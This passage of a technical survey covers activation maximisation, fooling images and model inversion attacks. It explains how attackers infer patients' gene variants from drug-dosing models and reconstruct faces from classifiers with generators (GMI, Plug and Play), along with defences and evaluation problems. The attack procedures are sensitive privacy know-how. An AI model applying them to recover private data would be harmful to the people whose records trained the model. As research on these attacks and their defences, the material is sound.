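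Simonyan and colleagues chose the score so that suppressing other classes would not help. With two classes that both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the first score to 4 and lowering the second to 0 both bring the first class to 0.88, but only the first change adds evidence for it. They also tried maximising the probability and found the pictures less clear. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a different reason for this, which depends on the derivative of the probability p_c:

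∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_j p_j·∂S_j/∂x)

With 1,000 classes, p_c may start at around 0.001, and the gradient of p_c is then tiny because it is multiplied by p_c. The gradient of log p_c is the same but without this factor, and the survey reports that maximising log p_c works well. The poor pictures may therefore have come from badly scaled steps rather than from the influence of other classes.

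Simonyan and colleagues also used the gradient without any search, computing it once at a real photograph. They displayed the size of each pixel's derivative as a "saliency map", which shows where small changes would affect the class score most. Unlike a maximised image, a saliency map describes the network's behaviour close to a real input. They used these maps to locate objects, although the network had never been given the objects' positions. Their error rate in a 2013 contest was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had that information.

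### Matching a whole layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of a photograph remains at each depth. Their feature inversion started from random noise. Apart from a rescaling of the image, it minimised

‖Φ(x) − Φ0‖² / ‖Φ0‖² + λ₁·Σ|x_ij|⁶ + λ₂·TV(x)

Here Φ0 stands for the photograph's activations in the chosen layer. The second term keeps pixel values within a reasonable range. The third is a total-variation penalty, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

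TV(x) = Σ_ij [(x_i,j+1 − x_ij)² + (x_i+1,j − x_ij)²]^(β/2)

Unlike the L2 penalty, total variation depends on how the pixels are arranged. For colour images, Mahendran and Vedaldi added up the penalties of the three colour channels. The exponent β determines how heavily sharp changes are penalised relative to gradual ones. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of pixels. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise is a single jump or four steps of 0.25. With β = 2, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the total for the four steps is only 0.25, so this favours gradual changes. They found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in some reconstructions. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but also washed out the edges.

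They inverted every layer of a copy of AlexNet, an image classifier, for 100 photographs that were not in its training data. The network has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by three fully connected ones.

| Part of the network | Average error | What the reconstructions kept |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution up to the ReLU after the second | 10.0–21.9% | nearly the whole picture |
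| Pooling after the second convolution up to the ReLU after the fourth | 13.3–18.4% | a faithful but fuzzier picture |
| Fifth convolution and its pooling | 19.0–25.7% | a faithful picture, fuzzier still |
| First two fully connected layers (4,096 numbers each) | 15.5–18.7% | parts similar to those in the original, but not identical |
| Last layer (1,000 class scores) | 8.5% | some recognisable elements |

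In one example, reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the deepest layers showed several copies of the bird or its parts, in different positions and sizes. These layers evidently preserve what is in a picture better than where it is.

The error in the table is the distance between the two sets of activations, divided by the average distance between the activations of different test photographs. It does not compare the pictures themselves. The last layer has the lowest error but the least faithful pictures, because many different images can match its 1,000 activations. Some of the fuzziness must also come from the penalty, whose weight Mahendran and Vedaldi chose partly by eye and made 100 times larger for the deepest layers than for the first few.

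When they reduced this weight to its lowest value for the last layer, the average error fell from 8.5% to 5.3%. They report that much weaker penalties produce images that match the activations very accurately but have "barely any resemblance to a natural image".

*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) replaced the search with a second network trained to turn activations back into images. This network recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. Such a network also learns what photographs usually look like, so some detail in its reconstructions may come from its training rather than the activations.

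### High confidence in unrecognisable images

In December 2014, a few days after Mahendran and Vedaldi's paper, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) reported a result that changed how researchers thought about these searches. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, they searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence, hoping that people would recognise them too. Most of the images were unrecognisable, and they called these "fooling images". The digit inversions of Lu and colleagues had also looked like noise, but they came from a much less accurate network. Nguyen and colleagues used LeNet, which got more than 99% of MNIST digits right, and a version of AlexNet with an error rate of 42.6% on ImageNet, close to the best published result for that design.

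Two of the three search methods were evolutionary and needed only the classifier's outputs. Both keep the best image found so far for each class. In each round, they pick one of these images at random, change it slightly and run the classifier on the result. If the new image scores higher than the current best for any class, it replaces that image. A changed copy of one class's best image can therefore become the best for another class.

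The two versions differed in how they represented an image. In the direct version, each pixel had its own values, which started as random noise and changed independently. In the indirect version, the algorithm evolved a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One change to the network can therefore affect the whole picture, and the results tend to have symmetries and repeated shapes. People had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures on the website Picbreeder, so the representation was capable of producing them.

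| Classifier | What evolved | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | CPPNs | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPNs | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Evolving pixels mostly failed on ImageNet, though it reached at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. For comparison, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports that AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real photographs was 60.3% overall and 86.7% for those it classified correctly. The evolved patterns therefore scored about as high as photographs that the network got right.

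The third method was gradient ascent on the class probability, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and stopping when confidence reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were again unrecognisable. There was some trade-off between recognisability and confidence. Adding an L2 penalty made the images somewhat clearer but lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. A stronger blur after each step made some images clearer still, but many classes then never reached 99%.

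Many of the CPPN images shared features with the class the network assigned them. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated shape, the network's confidence in many images fell slightly. The extra copies had raised its confidence even though real photographs rarely show, for example, many pairs of fox ears, so the researchers concluded that the network had learned local features more than the overall structure of objects.

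Some fooling images also worked on networks other than the one they were evolved for. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same top label as the first to 64.4% of the images evolved for the first, on average, though both networks were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same top label to about a fifth of the images. These rates are far above chance for 1,000 classes, so the images exploit features the networks share as well as peculiarities of a single network.

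### Training against fooling images

To try to prevent fooling, Nguyen and colleagues added CPPN fooling images to the training set as a separate class, retrained the network and ran the evolution again. On MNIST they repeated this cycle until they had 15 networks, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence for newly evolved images fell to 72.5% in one round but rose again to 99.15% for the last network.

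On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had learned to recognise the style of the images, and it put 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from Picbreeder in the fooling class. The lower median therefore doesn't show that the network could reject unrecognisable images of other kinds.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a similar problem with plain noise. They trained a network on MNIST until it no longer classified random noise as any digit, but one gradient step from the noise could still fool it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, searched near each noise image during training for the input the network classified most confidently,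 and trained the network to have low confidence on that input. They report much lower confidence far from the data, with an error rate on the original task similar to that of standard training.

### Why so many inputs score highly

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns p(label | x), which only requires it to separate the classes from one another. It divides the whole input space among the labels, and the region it assigns to "starfish" may be much larger than the region that pictures of starfish occupy. A model that also learned p(x) could recognise a fooling image as improbable and discount its label. They could not test this, because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a generative model of MNIST misclassified 97.5% of adversarial examples (real digits with small, deliberately chosen changes),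 so learning about the inputs does not by itself make a model robust.

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that fooling a network on small images did not require an elaborate search. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to an MNIST network and counted an error whenever it gave some digit a probability above 0.5. This happened for 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. To get a chosen class on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took one gradient step from a noise image. This worked 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They inferred that the rich patterns in the evolved images came from the search method and were not necessary to fool a network.

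Their explanation is that these networks are close to linear. In a ReLU network, a straight line away from the data eventually enters a region where the network is linear, and never leaves it. There, the difference between two class scores normally grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73%, and a difference of 10 gives it 99.995%. This is why ReLU classifiers are almost always highly confident far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues found. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that real inputs have a bounded range, which rules out arbitrarily high confidence. An argument about distant inputs therefore cannot fully explain fooling images whose pixel values are all valid.

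Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, estimated the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. Their method relies on how flat shapes intersect. In three dimensions, a random line usually meets a plane, because their dimensions add up to 3, but it usually misses another line. More generally, in a space of D dimensions, a random flat slice of dimension d tends to meet a flat set of dimension D − d or more. They started from a training image of another class, chose d random directions and searched only along combinations of them for an input of the target class. They define d* as the number of directions at which the search typically reaches a probability of 50% for that class, and take D − d* as the set's effective dimension.

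A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. For a network with more than 90% test accuracy, the effective dimension of every class was above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any class from an unrelated photograph. Effective dimension measures how widely a set spreads out around the starting image, not its volume. The search has no limits on pixel values, so some of the inputs it finds may not be valid images. Still, pictures of cats certainly do not fill most directions around a picture of a truck. Fort and colleagues also found that more accurate and more robust networks tend to have higher-dimensional class regions, which suggests that better classifiers do not necessarily have fewer high-scoring unnatural inputs.

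### What an unconstrained maximum leaves open

A network's behaviour on real data may barely constrain where its maximum lies. Suppose every real example has two inputs, and the second is always 0. The functions f(x) = x1 and g(x) = x1 + 3·x2 then agree on every example. Among inputs of length 1, f is highest at (1, 0), while g is highest at about (0.32, 0.95), an input unlike anything in the data. Gradient training leaves the weight on x2 at its random starting value, unless something else shrinks it, because the weight's gradient is proportional to x2 and so is always zero. Photographs are less extreme, but they vary very little in many directions, such as fine pixel-by-pixel noise, and training only weakly influences the weights in those directions.

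The maximum is still a property of the network, and it matters to anyone worried about deliberate deception. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, mention a security camera that accepts a noise pattern as a face. The red stitching in the evolved "baseball" also suggests that the class score depends on this feature. Whether the network uses it on ordinary photographs has to be tested on photographs, for example by removing the stitching from a real baseball.

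The other option is to restrict the search to more plausible images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties and obtained clearer pictures, and later methods searched only among the outputs of an image generator. Attackers who try to reconstruct private photographs restrict their searches for the same reason.

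## Model inversion as an attack on privacy (2014–2026)

The right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause severe bleeding. Medical researchers have therefore fitted linear models that predict the dose from a patient's age, height, other medicines and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. They often publish the model but keep the patients' records private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether someone with such a model could infer a patient's variants of these genes from their dose, and called this "model inversion".

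### Inferring a gene from a drug dose

The attacker in their study can query the model f and knows the patient's stable dose y, along with other facts such as age and race. The attacker also has statistics that researchers commonly publish: how frequent each value of each attribute is, and the standard deviation σ of the model's errors. Since a gene has only a few variants, the attacker can try them all:

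1. For each possible variant, complete the patient's record with that variant and with every combination of the other unknown attributes.
2. Run the model on each completed record x.
3. Give the record the weight exp(−(y − f(x))² / 2σ²) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · …, where pᵢ(xᵢ) is the frequency of the value xᵢ.
4. Add up the weights for each variant and choose the variant with the largest total.

Suppose a patient takes 3.2 mg, and the model predicts 5, 4 and 3 mg for the three possible VKORC1 variants, which have frequencies of 35%, 40% and 25%. If σ is 1 mg, the weights are 0.07, 0.29 and 0.25, so the attacker guesses the second variant. The third fits the dose best, but the second is more common. Multiplying the frequencies treats the attributes as independent. Real attributes are correlated, but an attacker who has only the separate frequencies doesn't know how.

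Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack on an international dataset, using 2,644 patients to train the dosing model and 853 for validation. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 variant is correct for 36% of patients. The attack was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than that, and came within about 5 points of a model trained on the private records to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common variant is correct for 75% of patients, and neither the attack nor the model trained to predict the gene was more accurate.

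For VKORC1, the attack was only about 3 percentage points more accurate on patients in the training set than on other patients. Most of its success therefore came from a relation between gene and dose that holds for patients in general, so a patient who refused to contribute a record would still be exposed to the attack.

The researchers also tried differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With a differentially private linear model at ε = 1, the attack predicted VKORC1 only 5 points better than the simple guess, but at ε = 20 it did almost as well as on the original model. In simulated clinical trials, models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other harm, to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard fixed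 starting dose. No tested setting both protected the gene and kept the model medically useful.

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) applied a similar enumeration to decision trees, which predict an answer by running a series of tests on a record. The online service BigML let users publish such trees together with the number of training records that had followed each path. One tree was trained on a survey about steak that also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner. With the counts, the attack found only 21.1% of the respondents who had admitted cheating, but everyone it identified had admitted it. Without the counts, 85.7% of the people it identified had admitted it. On a larger survey, the attack with counts again identified no one wrongly, but found only 0.7% of the people who had given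 the sensitive answer.

These leaks depended much more on whose records were in the training data. When the researchers trained new trees on half of the records, the attacks were far more precise for people in that half, by as much as 70 points.

### Recovering faces from confidence scores

Trying every possibility is hopeless for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. For face recognition, Fredrikson and colleagues therefore used gradient descent. The attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the classifier's labels, and minimises

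c(x) = 1 − p(name | x)

starting from a black image. The search takes up to 5,000 steps and gives up when 100 steps bring no improvement. In substance this is activation maximisation of a class probability, but the aim is to learn what a particular person looks like.

They attacked three classifiers trained to recognise the faces of 40 people. The dataset had ten black-and-white photographs of each person, seven of them for training. The classifiers were a softmax with no hidden layer, a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, and a stacked denoising autoencoder with two hidden layers. For the autoencoder, they searched among the codes of its first layer. After each step they decoded the image, removed noise, sharpened it and encoded it again. This kept the search closer to plausible faces, much as later attacks do with image generators.

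To test the results, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared each reconstruction with photographs of five people and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was not there. The classifier had not trained on the photographs of the target used in the test. With reconstructions from the softmax classifier, workers answered correctly 75% of the time, and when the target was among the five, they identified the target up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Accuracy was lower for the other networks, but still at least twice that of guessing.

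The paper also reports an accuracy of close to 95% for "skilled" workers, defined as those who completed at least five of the tasks and got at least 75% of them right. The figure is high partly because these workers were selected for accuracy. The averages over all workers are better evidence of how recognisable the faces were.

The softmax classifier was unusually easy to invert. During training, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a person's photographs to that person's row of weights and subtracts multiples of everyone else's. Apart from its starting values, the row is therefore a weighted sum of training photographs. With no hidden layer, the gradient on the input is a combination of these rows, so the attack produces something like an average of the person's photographs, minus what other people's photographs have in common. Hidden layers break this direct link between weights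 and photographs. The autoencoder made the fewest errors on new photographs (3.3%, against 7.5% for the softmax classifier) but gave the blurriest reconstructions.

An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly and recording how the confidence changes. This takes about 20,000 queries per step. It worked for the softmax classifier in about a minute, but would have taken 50 to 80 days for either of the others. Rounding the reported confidence defeats this method because it hides most small changes. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the softmax classifier's scores to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. Rounding offers no protection against an attacker who has the weights. For decision trees, Fredrikson and colleagues found that splitting on the sensitive attribute first could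 reduce the attack's accuracy to 1 point above guessing without making the tree less accurate. They did not test attacks adapted to either countermeasure.

### Searching a generator's codes

The face attack failed on deep convolutional networks. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, ran it against three of them, the networks gave the resulting images the intended labels, but the images were meaningless patterns like the fooling images of 2014. Their own method, the Generative Model Inversion attack (GMI), searches only among images that a generator can produce. Most later attacks share its basic form:

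minimise over w: −log P(y | G(w)) + λ·L_prior(w)

Here w is a code, a list of numbers that the generator G turns into an image, and P(y | G(w)) is the probability that the attacked network assigns to the target label y for that image. L_prior replaces the penalty R(x), and the search changes w instead of the pixels.

The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator tries to make realistic images from random codes, while a discriminator D tries to tell them from real ones. GMI works in two stages:

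1. The attacker trains a GAN on public photographs of other people. An added term rewards the generator if different codes give images that the attacked network represents differently. Otherwise many codes might look the same to the network, and the search could not choose between them.
2. The attacker minimises −D(G(z)) − 100·log P(y | G(z)) over the code z, for 1,500 steps from each of five random starting codes. The result with the highest probability for the target label is the reconstruction.

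In the main experiment, the private data were 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The public photographs came from the same collection but showed other people. A reconstruction counted as correct if a separate classifier, trained to recognise the same 1,000 people with 96% accuracy, labelled it as the right person.

| Attacked network | 2015 method | GMI | GMI, target among the top five |
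|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 46% | 76% |

A realistic face is weak evidence by itself that an attack worked, because the generator makes realistic faces whatever the attacked network contains. Zhang and colleagues therefore included a control that used only the public data, and it scored 0% on all three networks. The control matters even more when the attacker already has part of a photograph. GMI scored 78% to 82% when the centre of the face was covered, but the control also reached 34%. The control's score came from the visible parts of the face and general knowledge of faces, so only the difference between the two scores can come from the attacked network.

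The evaluation used a separate classifier because a reconstruction may contain meaningless features that suit only the network it was made for. But this classifier came from the same published model as the attacked face.evoLVe network, which had the highest score, so the safeguard is weaker for that network. The similar result for ResNet-152 suggests that this shared origin did not account for most of GMI's success.

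### Does a better classifier leak more?

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects a model's accuracy to its vulnerability. If the attacker has no other facts about the target, the argument takes only a few lines. Let p(x) be the distribution of all faces, which the attacker is assumed to know, and p(x | y) the true distribution of photographs of person y. From the model's predictions, Bayes' rule gives the attacker an estimate of what this person looks like:

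p_f(x | y) = p_f(y | x) · p(x) / p_f(y)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this estimate is from the truth. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it equals

E[log p(x | y)] − E[log p(x)] − E[log p_f(y | x) − log p_f(y)]

where E is the average over real photographs of the person. Only the last average depends on the model. It is the model's predictive power for this person, that is, how much seeing the photograph raises the log-probability of the right name. A model with more predictive power therefore gives the attacker a better estimate.

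The theorem is about what a class looks like, and it would hold even for a model that had memorised none of its training photographs. It also assumes that the attacker can recover the whole distribution, whereas GMI finds only a few points. In the experiments, networks with more predictive power were generally easier to attack.

The same distinction helps explain why differential privacy worked less well here than for warfarin. Zhang and colleagues could not train a useful face recogniser with differential privacy, so they used handwritten digits. GMI still beat the public-data control at ε = 0.1, and tightening ε from 1 to 0.1 sometimes helped the attack. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one record, but thousands of images share the general shape of a digit. In the warfarin study, a small ε added so much noise that the model lost part of the relation between gene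 and dose, which weakened the attack but also made the model dangerous to patients.

### Plug and Play Attacks

GMI worked best when the public and private photographs were similar. When the public photographs came from another collection, its accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and aligning and cropping the faces recovered only part of the loss. Later attacks adapted the generator more closely to the target. In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2021) trained a GAN specifically for inversion, using the attacked network's predictions. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) searched for a distribution of codes that would give both accurate and varied images. Both methods need extra training for each new target.

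Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, used one ready-made generator against many networks instead. The generator, StyleGAN2, first converts a random code z into an intermediate code w, in which features such as hair and glasses are easier to change separately. The attack then searches over w:

1. Generate images from 2,000 random codes and keep the 200 that the attacked network scores highest for the target.
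2. Improve each code by gradient descent, cropping and resizing the image at random before every step.
3. Apply 100 further random crops to each finished image and average the network's scores.
4. Keep the 50 images with the highest averages.

The random crops favour features that the network recognises at different positions and sizes, because a pattern that fools the network only in one exact arrangement tends to fail when the image is cropped. The attack has no discriminator term, because one would tie the result to the style of the generator's training images.

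Struppek and colleagues also changed the loss. With the usual classification loss, −log p, the derivative with respect to the target's raw score is p − 1. Once the network is 99% confident, this is only −0.01, so the image hardly changes any more, even if it still has the wrong hair or nose from its random starting code. The new loss is the Poincaré distance, taken from hyperbolic geometry:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

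Here u holds the raw scores divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v has 0.9999 for the target and 0 for every other class. If three classes have raw scores of 10, 2 and −2, the first class's probability is already 99.97%. But u is about (0.71, 0.14, −0.14), still far from v, so the search keeps changing the face.

For the comparison with earlier attacks, the generators were trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits with hair and backgrounds, while the target network was trained on tightly cropped faces of actors from the FaceScrub collection. An evaluation classifier recognised the targeted person in 88.46% of the Plug and Play images, against 61.63% for the variational attack, 13.11% for GMI and 5.72% for the method of Chen and colleagues. Against other FaceScrub networks, Plug and Play scored 93% to 95%. With a generator trained on faces in works of art, it still scored 73%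 to 80%.

Struppek and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method one at a time. The full method reached an accuracy of 93.95% on one network. Replacing their loss with the usual one reduced this to 76.02%, and skipping the final selection reduced it to 80.46%. Leaving out the random crops during the search lowered it by less than 2 points. Because of the final selection, the reported accuracy describes only the quarter of the images that scored best on the attacked network.

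The paper warns about such figures. Three of its example images score close to 1.0 for the same person, although none shares that person's characteristic features. An attacker who has never seen the person would find it very hard to tell these images from good reconstructions. Their average scores fell to almost zero under random crops, which was the reason for the final selection. The researchers also called for evaluations that include human judgement.

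The attack was still a standard test in October 2026, when *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) used it on 100 people per network. The paper used IF-GMI in the same experiments. IF-GMI also adjusts the generator's intermediate features, so it can produce images that no single code would.

### Attacks without gradients, and a defence

GMI and Plug and Play need the attacked network's weights. The attack in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) needs only the predicted label for each query. Its search moves away from the boundary of the target class, towards images that the network labels more securely. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* introduces a label-only attack for the older problem of inferring one attribute of a person's record, and reports that it works as well as a version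 that uses confidence scores. The paper also found that some groups in the training data, for example by gender or race, can be more vulnerable than others. Rounding confidence scores is not a general defence, because these label-only attacks do not use them.

A defence called MID trains the network with a penalty on the mutual information between its input and output, which measures how much the output reveals about the input. The penalty can't remove all of this information, because identifying 1,000 equally common people without error requires the output to carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information about the photograph. MID can reduce what the output reveals beyond this, such as the lighting or the expression, but going below 10 bits would make the network confuse people. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues shows the same conflict between accuracy and privacy.

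### What the generator filters out

A generator changes every step of the search, as well as excluding ugly results at the end. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that the gradient of the inversion loss with respect to the image is surprisingly noisy. For ordinary classifiers, it points largely away from the generator's manifold, the curved surface formed by all the images the generator can make.

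The chain rule explains what happens to this noise. Let g be the gradient on the image and J the matrix of derivatives of the generator's pixels with respect to its code. The gradient on the code is Jᵀg, so a small step with step size η changes the image by approximately

−η·J·Jᵀ·g

The result always lies in the tangent space, the set of directions in which changing the code can move the image. If the columns of J are perpendicular and have length one, J·Jᵀ·g is exactly the projection of g onto this space. Suppose an image has two pixels and the generator can change only the first. If g is (1, 10), it points about 84 degrees away from the only direction in which the generator can move the image, and the search keeps the 1 and discards the 10.

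Peng and colleagues proposed that a network is more vulnerable when its gradients align more closely with the generator's manifold. They tested this with a training objective that increases the alignment, and the results supported their hypothesis. They also found a way to improve the alignment during an attack without further training, which made existing attacks more successful. If their hypothesis is right, vulnerability depends partly on which generator the attacker has.

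Projection removes patterns that no generated face could contain, but the result can still be a realistic face of the wrong person, because that face also lies on the manifold.

### Do the reconstructions show the right person?

An evaluation classifier can make the same mistake as the attacked network, since both were trained on the same photographs to identify the same people. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) rechecked 27 combinations of attack, network and data using Gemini 2.0, a model that handles text and images, as the judge instead. They showed it each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target and asked it to answer yes or no to whether they showed the same person. The table gives some of the results.

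| Attack | Generator's training images | Attacked network and its data | Evaluation classifier | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play | FFHQ portraits | ResNet18, FaceScrub | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| Plug and Play | FFHQ portraits | MaxViT, FaceScrub | 79.48% | 30.19% |
| Plug and Play | dog portraits | ResNeSt-101, dog breeds | 81.98% | 74.58% |
| IF-GMI | faces in art | ResNet18, FaceScrub | 72.50% | 1.56% |
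| LOMMA | other CelebA faces | VGG16, CelebA | 90.13% | 79.93% |
| LOMMA | FFHQ portraits | VGG16, CelebA | 63.07% | 55.27% |
| KEDMI | FFHQ portraits | VGG16, CelebA | 42.47% | 38.07% |

KEDMI is the method of Chen and colleagues, and LOMMA is a later attack that uses additional models to avoid overfitting to the attacked network. No combination reached 80% success when scored with Gemini, although several had scored above 90% with the usual classifier. Scoring with Gemini also changes some rankings. Plug and Play was 11.91 points less successful against MaxViT than against ResNet18 when scored with the classifier, but 1.82 points more successful when scored with Gemini. Studies of defences have relied on the same classifiers, so they could also rank defences incorrectly.

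The totals can also be close when the classifier and Gemini disagree about individual images. For KEDMI in the last row, they differ by only about 4 points because the classifier's errors in opposite directions almost cancelled out. The classifier accepted 44.31% of the images that Gemini accepted and 41.33% of those that Gemini rejected, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. For Plug and Play on ResNet18, the corresponding figures were 94.58% and 90.09%.

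### Failed reconstructions as adversarial examples

An ordinary adversarial example gets a new label after a small change. A "Type I" adversarial example is the reverse: it looks clearly different to a person, but the network keeps the old label. If x is a real photograph of the target, x′ the altered input, f the network and o an ideal observer, the conditions are

f(x′) = f(x) and o(x′) ≠ o(x)

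A failed reconstruction meets both conditions because the attacked network classifies it as the target, as it does the real photograph, while the ideal observer sees someone else. Failed reconstructions and adversarial examples are also found in similar ways, by changing an input to raise the network's confidence. Adversarial examples often transfer to other networks trained on similar data for the same task, and Ho and colleagues argue that this is why the evaluation classifier also mistakes failed reconstructions for the target.

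To test this, they took the reconstructions from the Plug and Play attack on ResNet18 that did not show the target and, as a control, the same number of natural FFHQ faces. None of the natural faces were of people in FaceScrub, and each was assigned a FaceScrub name at random. The evaluation classifier gave the target's name to 89.04% of the failed reconstructions, but the assigned name to only 0.94% of the natural faces. With a classifier of another design, the rates were 73.95% and 0.22%. For a different attack on CelebA, they were 97.55% and 0%.

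But the definition covers more than deceptive patterns. A photograph of a lookalike would meet both conditions if the network confused the two people. A failed reconstruction may have the target's hair, age and face shape without being recognisable as the target, and a classifier that has to choose one of the people it was trained to recognise may reasonably pick the target because of these similarities. The natural faces do not test this possibility, because they were given random names and most would not resemble the assigned person. A stricter control would use natural faces chosen for their resemblance to the target. The experiment shows that the evaluation classifier accepts most failed reconstructions, but it does not show how many contain adversarial features and how many are partial likenesses.

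### How reliable is the new judge?

Gemini is also a trained network, so Ho and colleagues measured its errors on real FaceScrub photographs. It recognised 93.84% of pairs showing the same person and wrongly matched 4.41% of pairs showing different people. Qwen2.5VL did somewhat worse, with 88.51% and 5.50%. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions.

If Gemini made errors at the same rates on reconstructions, they would hardly affect the main result. Let s be the true share of successful Plug and Play images for ResNet18. Then

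0.9384·s + 0.0441·(1 − s) = 0.2837

which gives s = 26.8%. For the usual figure of 91.39% to be right, Gemini would have to reject about 69% of the successful reconstructions, against roughly 6% of real photographs.

Some evidence suggests that Gemini's error rates do change on generated images. For IF-GMI with a generator trained on art, Gemini accepted only 1.56% of the reconstructions, compared with 4.41% of pairs of real photographs showing different people. One would expect a higher figure for IF-GMI even if every reconstruction had failed. Gemini may reject a face partly because it looks painted, since its instructions mention ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, but not artistic style. The low score therefore probably understates how much of the person's appearance some of these images reveal.

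Ho and colleagues report that Gemini's verdicts agree well with human evaluation. Human judgements are the most direct evidence about disputed reconstructions, because the classifier and Gemini give different verdicts on them even though both are accurate on real photographs. Collecting these judgements would resemble the 2015 test with Mechanical Turk workers, but with far better images.

The judge is also given four real photographs of the target, which an attacker would not have. If 28% of the Plug and Play images are right, an attacker who keeps 50 images per person has on average about 14 that show the target and 36 that do not, and can use only the attacked network's scores to tell them apart. Even the images that show the target give the person's general appearance and do not reproduce a particular training photograph, which Struppek and colleagues state they never aimed to do.

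## Image priors and feature visualisation (2015–2026)

Researchers who visualise units restrict their searches for much the same reason as attackers who reconstruct faces, because an unrestricted search produces noise. But a visualisation cannot be checked against a true image, the way a reconstructed face can be checked against photographs of the target, so readers need to know what the restriction has added.

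The early restrictions were simple image operations, such as blurring the picture slightly at every step. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write such methods as

x ← r(x) + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

where a(x) is the unit's value and r is any operation that makes an image more regular. Unlike a penalty, r needs no derivative. Most of these operations correct only local properties, such as how much neighbouring pixels differ, so a search for "bell pepper" tends to produce shiny green fragments all over the image instead of one pepper. Perhaps the network learned only the fragments. But a search that changes pixels separately also has trouble arranging distant parts of a picture, and the image alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

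In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published DeepDream on Google's research blog. It maximises the sum of the squared values of all the units in a layer. The derivative of a² is 2a·∂a/∂x, so a unit with a value of 3 has six times as much influence on the next step as a unit with a value of 0.5. Starting from a photograph, the search exaggerates whatever the layer already detects there. Mahendran and Vedaldi's caricatures do the same but keep each unit's weight fixed instead of letting it change with the picture.

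### Feature visualisation step by step

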